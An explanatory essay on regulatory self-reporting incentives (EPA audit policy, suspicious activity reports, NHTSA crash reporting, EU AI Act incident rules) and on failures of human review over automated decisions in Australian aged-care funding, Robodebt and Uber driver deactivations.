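The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties for self-reported violations since 1995. Under the 2000 version of its audit policy, a company must meet nine conditions. For example, it must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and ordinarily correct it within 60. It must also find the violation before the government or someone else would have. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

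A company that meets all nine conditions does not pay the part of the penalty based on the seriousness of the violation, though the EPA may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. A company that found the violation by accident rather than through a systematic audit gets a 75% reduction in that part. If that part would have been $1 million, the company pays $250,000. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, it does better to stay silent if the chance of detection is below 25%. The policy thus gives companies a reason to set up audits, but perhaps too little reason to report violations they find by accident.

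*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. This is expected under the condition, since recent enforcement makes detection seem more likely.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined whether plants that report their own violations police themselves better, by comparing them with similar plants that had not reported. Regulators shifted inspections away from the plants that reported. On average, those plants went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust was justified. But companies chose whether to report, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the policy from the effect of having managers who were already inclined to clean up.

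Other evidence suggests that companies tend to disclose less serious violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations more often concerned reporting, less often concerned emissions, and were typically fairly minor. These findings are compatible with Toffel and Short's, because a well-run plant may have only minor violations to report. But if a regulator rewards self-reports with fewer inspections, a company could learn to disclose a minor violation each year, such as a late form, to avoid inspections of its emissions.

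No software made the decisions in these studies. Unlike a late form, a single software fault may affect every customer, so k can be large even when the fault is simple. If a financial regulator copied the EPA's discounts, firms might report small coding errors but not a program that had overcharged 50,000 people.

### Reports too numerous to use

Heavier penalties for failing to report can make reports useless. Takáts (2011) shows how in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, which models banks that must report possible money laundering to the government. A bank cannot be sure which transactions are criminal. It pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be, while a needless report costs it little. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions it finds less and less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns as little as if the bank had reported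 nothing.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a report costs a bank $100 and the government has a 5% chance of discovering an unreported crime. With a fine of $1 million, failing to report a criminal transaction costs the bank $50,000 on average, so it reports any transaction with more than a 0.2% chance of being criminal. With a fine of $20 million, the cut-off falls to 0.01%. If one ordinary transaction in 5,000 (0.02%) involves laundering, the bank then reports every ordinary transaction. Takáts proposes lower fines, and a fee for each report to make banks more selective. A $900 fee would raise the cut-off in this example from 0.01% to 0.1%.

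US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects them. Software usually raises the first alert, and staff decide what to file. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), from the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

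That 4% probably understates how many reports are useful. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and a report may become useful years later, when a name in it appears in another case. The survey is also old, and banks have an interest in showing that the reports are a burden. Still, regulators seem to accept part of the complaint. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies clarified that banks do not have to document every decision not to file, which removes one reason for filing just to be safe.

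A regulator of automated decisions would face the same difficulty if it fined firms heavily for every fault they failed to report. Firms might send it a notice for each software patch, and its staff would have to sample or score the reports to find the serious ones.

### Crash reports and the severity line

Regulators usually limit reports from firms by setting a severity threshold. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used one since June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or with driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. This software steers vehicles rather than deciding applications, but here too the firm usually learns of a problem before the regulator does.

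Until 2025, companies had to report the more serious crashes within a day, including any with a death, an injury that needed hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a vehicle towed away. They also had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly. In its first release of the data, in June 2022, NHTSA counted 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 of vehicles with driver assistance. No injuries were reported in 108 of the 130 automated vehicle crashes.

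A change that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. A driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported merely because a vehicle was towed away, and a minor crash of an automated vehicle has to be reported only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Staff should have fewer reports of minor crashes to read, but totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable. If 50 of the 108 crashes without injuries had fallen below the new limit, the total would have dropped from 130 to 80, or by 38%, even though the same number of crashes had happened. A fair comparison has to use only the kinds of crash that companies had to report both before and after the change.

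The new limit also gives companies some discretion, because an employee has to estimate the damage. NHTSA would need repair records for unreported crashes to check whether estimates cluster just under the limit. Minor crashes can also matter for safety, since a vehicle that repeatedly misjudges parked cars at low speed may do the same at high speed.

The counts also depend on what firms can detect. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first release. Its cars send data to the company automatically, so it could learn of crashes that a rival would discover only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to rank manufacturers by these totals. For the same reason, a bank with good monitoring could look worse than a careless competitor.

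A firm's report can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The severity threshold worked in that NHTSA learned of the crash promptly, but the agency had to find out about the dragging from another source.

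### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker ordinarily has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. The maker may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

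The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will start with the other postponed rules for them, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. California already has a narrower duty, which since January 2026 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. That law is about catastrophic dangers and would not cover a bank's wrongly refused loans.

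For automated decisions, fundamental rights are the most relevant part of the European definition of a serious incident and the hardest to apply. A death is easy to recognise, but discrimination by a hiring program may be visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, as happened with the racial gap in US tax audits. The employer holds those decisions, while the software's maker has the main duty to report. The Act requires the employer to tell the maker about any serious incident it identifies, and the maker to monitor its system after sale. If neither compares the outcomes for different groups, neither becomes aware of the incident and the 15-day reporting period does not begin.

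## Three cases in which review failed or came late

The help-desk employee in Marlow's case could see the mistake but could not correct it. The people who assess how much home care older Australians need have been in much the same position since November 2025. They interview applicants and record the answers, but an algorithm sets the funding, and they have to accept its result even when they think it is wrong. Review failed at different points in two other disputes, over Australian welfare debts and Uber drivers' accounts.

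### What assessors enter and what the algorithms set

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of home services for older people. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and works through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. Depending on the answers, the assessor may add one or more of 11 standard clinical tests for things such as memory, mobility and depression.

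The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the algorithm that sets funding. The first is what the person can do, and the second is how far they already get the help they need. The third is "compounding factors", which make one person's case more complex than others that look similar. The algorithm uses these layers to assign the person to one of eight funding levels or to a more basic support programme, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing home support.

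The eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a mistake of one level changes the amount by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

A separate algorithm sets the applicant's priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. Figures from earlier in the year showed that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting. Many were presumably very frail and would have died anyway, so this number doesn't measure harm done by the algorithm. But an applicant given the wrong priority category may die before a review can correct it.

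### An override button that assessors may not use

According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department withdrew it before the tool went live. On the eve of the launch, officials prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Assessors had to accept the tool's result if they planned to recommend ongoing home support, but they could still override it to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a nursing home. The rule made no exception for First Nations applicants, although assessors could choose clinical tests designed for them.

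The override button stayed in the software, which prompts assessors to enter a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor how often they did so and to raise any improper use with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so employers had good reason to discourage staff from using the button. Unlike in Poland's employment service, where some managers discouraged overrides that the rules allowed, the department's position was that the rules did not allow them.

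The department relied on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each funding level. In the department's view, those criteria are so prescriptive that nobody can lawfully approve a level other than the one the tool produces. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, disagreed. In his March 2026 *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026), he pointed out that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments, and that nobody had suggested to his committee that guidelines would forbid overrides.

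A rule can leave no room for an override without mentioning one, so Scarr's point is not decisive. If the criteria lead to level 3, an official who approves level 4 has broken the rule. But the department's papers weaken its argument. In October 2025, an official wrote that the Rules set out only the first two layers of the algorithm and omit the equations for the third. A reader therefore can't work out the full result from the Rules, which makes it harder to argue that the Rules alone dictate it. The department withheld its legal advice when it released the papers, so outsiders can't tell how it dealt with this point.

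Assessors have more room to change a result when the answers behind it are wrong. An assessment delegate, the person at the assessment organisation who approves services, can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. This may tempt an assessor who dislikes the result to recheck the answers. Sometimes that will uncover a genuine mistake, but it also lets a determined assessor change answers to get a different result. The department would find it hard to tell from the final answers which had happened, whereas an open override comes with a stated reason.

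### The System Governor's power

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, the System Governor, who heads the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, is responsible for what automated programs do and can override a decision that "isn't correct", according to the department's public guide to the Act, *Automating administrative processes*. The System Governor can delegate this part of the job to senior executives in the department, the heads of the payment agencies Centrelink and Medicare, and the Secretary of Veterans' Affairs, but assessors are not among the listed delegates.

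The guide does not define "correct". On a narrow reading, a decision is incorrect if the program failed to apply the Rules, for example because it misread an answer. On a broad reading, it is also incorrect if the funding does not suit the person's clinical needs. The department's view of section 81-10 supports the narrow reading. If the Rules allow only one funding level, a System Governor who substituted another would break them.

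In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let assessment delegates replace a decision that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. This supports the same reading, though not conclusively, because he wanted to give the power to different people. Most likely, "incorrect" does not cover a result that follows the Rules but is wrong for the person. In practice, this makes the power similar to the one over computer decisions in Australian migration law, which requires a program fault.

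Neither the guide nor the released papers record anyone using the power to change a home-care classification, although the department redacted the papers heavily. The department must publish information about its automation in its annual reports, which could easily include the number of overrides. The reports would also need to state how cases reach the System Governor, because the guide describes no trigger.

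The System Governor may not always have had an automated decision to override. In October 2025, a departmental email described assessment delegates as making classification decisions. In December, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) listed decisions on ongoing home-support funding and on priority as automated. Delegates have no discretion over decisions the program makes, and the override power applies only to those decisions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

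### The work that moved to internal review

An applicant who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, and Liao later put the total since November at 989. In the 2024–25 financial year, under the old assessment system, there were 170. The monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to roughly 140. Liao describes a nearly sixfold rise because he compares the total for about seven months with the total for twelve.

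By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. The four outcomes that Liao reports add up to only 541.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

The reversal rate depends on which requests one counts. Reviewers changed the decision in 22% of all finalised cases, but in 59% of the 224 cases where they either affirmed or changed it. More than half of the finalised requests ended because the applicant withdrew or had no standing, and neither outcome shows whether the original decision was right. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment solved their problem, and others because they were too ill to continue.

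Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If the pace stayed about the same, the 989 review requests in seven months would be less than 1% of assessments. People who received too little funding often didn't know how the tool had scored them, so some with good grounds for a review may not have asked for one. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints about aged care, reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy in the tool's first months.

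It is also unclear what a reviewer could correct. If the Rules permit only the tool's result, they bind the reviewer as well as the assessor, and a person whose answers were accurate but whose funding was too low could go through the whole review and get the same result. In that case, many of the 132 changes may have come from correcting the answers or repeating the assessment, though the published totals don't include reasons.

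### The case for one rule

The department has a serious reason for not giving assessors the last word. Funding is limited, and two people with similar needs should receive the same amount whichever assessor they meet. Assessors see only the person in front of them, so they may be generous in ways that leave less for people still waiting. A central review team can apply one standard to every case. It is also more likely to notice a recurring fault, which assessors in separate organisations might each take for a one-off.

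An invented example shows how the cost of overrides depends on the assessors' accuracy. Suppose the algorithm places 10,000 people out of 100,000 one level too low. Assessors who can override it correct 70% of these errors, but they also move 5% of the correctly placed people up a level. They would raise 7,000 people who need more help and 4,500 who do not. If a level is worth A$10,000 a year on average, the unneeded increases would cost A$45 million a year, enough to fund almost 4,200 people at the lowest level. If assessors wrongly raised only 1%, the cost would fall to A$9 million. A department worried about the higher cost should find out how often assessors would make this mistake rather than assume it.

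The department supports the algorithm by citing the data behind it, which came from more than 22,000 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review those data, and the review is among the released papers. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run a classification system for a period without letting it determine funding. Its opinion took into account that a human might still make the final decision, and its remit did not include judging whether the system was good enough to replace that human. Fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for depression and incontinence, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Very few took the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial.

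The trial was therefore useful for designing the algorithm, but it didn't show that the algorithm could safely make final decisions. Ideally, a study would compare assessments with the services people later received and how well they fared, but critics quoted by Hindustan Times found no published evidence of one. The designers had instead asked experts to estimate how much support each set of answers called for. Each of the 11 clinical tests also has its own error rate, and the errors can compound when an algorithm combines the results.

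Consistency is also less valuable if the algorithm is consistently wrong about a certain kind of case. On 3 June the government announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were getting worse. The new route is a severity threshold based on diagnosis, which is quick and easy to apply but does not help people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

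The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) criticises the programme's purpose as well as its accuracy, arguing that it had become increasingly focused on managing demand and rationing resources when it should help people stay independent. If the aim is to ration, the algorithm could work as intended and still give people less than a clinician would recommend. An override would then bring the dispute about money into every assessment, which may be partly why the government resisted it.

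### Parliament and the Ombudsman

In June, The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication, reported that the government's first response, a "rapid review" of how the programme sets priorities, would not consider human oversight. On 2 July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, according to *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), a statement from the Australian Greens, one of the sponsoring parties. The governing Labor Party voted against the bill, which still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

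Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* explains that the bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. They could not correct results that were too high. Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the result was wrong could ask for a reassessment. The bill's supporters cited more than 150 examples of wrong results collected by Ageing Australia, which represents care providers. These show that people in the industry saw a problem, but the examples were not a random sample, and providers earn more when their clients have more funding.

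Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that on the day of the vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight. Later that month the government announced that assessors could refer complex cases to the department. Liao explains that assessors can change the system's inputs but that the algorithm still determines the outcome. The advocacy network called the plan sensible but wanted to know how people could appeal. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to open in January 2027, 14 months after assessors lost the power to override the algorithm.

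A central route needs enough staff. If assessors referred one in 50 of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive 4,000 cases. That is more than twice the annual rate of existing review requests, 383 of which were still open in early June. The department could reduce the number by defining "exceptional" narrowly, but then many wrong results would never qualify.

In his report, published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The trials the department cited to defend the tool had involved earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. He said that the IAT was a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, a department official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that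 independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, since a formula may be simple enough to check but still unpublished. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce its results.

His findings are strong evidence about the law, the explanations and the lack of oversight, but he did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's report that many outcomes were inappropriate rests on concerns people had raised, not on a measured sample.

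The Ombudsman also found that the department had not made sure that assessment organisations carried out the quality checks in their contracts, or that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. This complicates his main recommendation, that people in these organisations be able to correct the algorithm, because some of them may not be qualified to do so. But denying assessors the override wouldn't solve the problem, because an unqualified assessor can also enter poor answers, and the algorithm has no other information about the applicant. The department needs to check assessors' qualifications either way.

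The department noted the recommendation without accepting it and pointed to its own, narrower escalation process. In November, a Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman. One of the 19 recommendations in its interim report was to change the law immediately so that a person can intervene at the point of assessment. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

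That review could answer the question the Ombudsman left open by drawing past assessments at random and having independent clinicians reassess the same people without seeing the algorithm's result. The department could also ask assessors to record their own choice of level before they see the algorithm's. These records would not change anyone's funding, but after a few months the department would know where assessors and the algorithm disagree, and the clinicians could judge which was right more often.

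### Robodebt: rulings that stayed in their own files

Home-care assessors lacked the power to correct decisions. In the Robodebt welfare scheme, an appeal tribunal did correct decisions, but its rulings did not end the use of the method that had produced the debts.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a method called income averaging to claim that people had been overpaid benefits. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits while out of work in the second, averaging would assign her A$500 of income in every fortnight, and she would appear to have been overpaid.

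Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, examined why rulings like his had so little effect. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and the department that ran the scheme could accept a loss, deal with that one debt, and keep using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to the second tier, where a ruling against averaging would have been public. It also lacked an adequate system for identifying rulings that raised a serious legal problem and sending them to people who could act.

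The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. This was more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, and by then the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A better way of passing such rulings to senior officials might not have stopped the scheme sooner, because government lawyers had already questioned the method in 2014. But it would have made it much harder for those officials to claim that they didn't know about the legal problem.

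Each successful appeal corrected one debt but did not lead to a search for similar cases like the one Marlow's director ordered. An agency can build such a search into its procedures. For example, it could send any ruling that rejects a method, and not just the method's result in one case, to the head of the agency within a fixed number of days, with a count of the other decisions that depend on the method.

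The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public access to the underlying rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation in its aged care system.

### Uber: a reviewer in name

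Uber can deactivate a driver's account when its software detects signs of fraud, and the driver then loses work through the app. Several deactivated drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands, and the company replied that its staff had reviewed their cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated, which brought them under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2026 Uber received a data protection fine over automatic account deactivation, in a case that began with complaints from 171 people.

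The formal power to change the decision was less of a problem here, since a company can restore an account whenever it likes. The drivers lacked somebody who would weigh the evidence before they lost their income. A fine punishes the company and gives it a reason to improve its reviews, but a driver who wants to work again still needs an Uber employee to look at the case and reverse the decision.

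### Where each chain broke

| Case | Who could spot the error | What was missing | What brought it to wider notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care funding | The assessor | Authority to change the result | Complaints, the Senate and the Ombudsman |
| Robodebt | The tribunal | A route from a ruling to someone who could stop the method | A Federal Court case |
| Uber accounts | The driver | A real human assessment before deactivation | Court cases and complaints |

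A remedy for one of these failures would have done little to fix the others. More legal power would not have helped Uber's reviewers if they were merely confirming what the software had found. The tribunal could already set aside a Robodebt debt, and giving it more power over individual cases would not have made anyone read its rulings. Aged care assessors could send every disagreement to the department, but on the department's reading of the Rules, nobody there could act on a purely clinical one.

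Random audits would not have caught the problem in all three cases either. Independent clinicians repeating the assessments for a random sample of home-care decisions would have shown how often the algorithm was wrong. But auditors sampling Robodebt debts would have found no errors if they had accepted averaging as the correct method, because the software was applying it as designed. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals had a similar problem because its reviewers applied a more lenient standard than the court did.

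These cases are known because they went badly enough for courts, a royal commission and an ombudsman to examine them. An agency whose officials correct their software's mistakes seldom makes the news, so three failures cannot show how often review fails. They also cannot show what would have happened under a different design. Assessors with an override might have raised funding for the right people or for the most persistent ones. A single case can show that a particular gap is possible. An official can check for the same gap by following one wrong decision through their own agency, from the first person who could notice the error to the first person who could change the decision.
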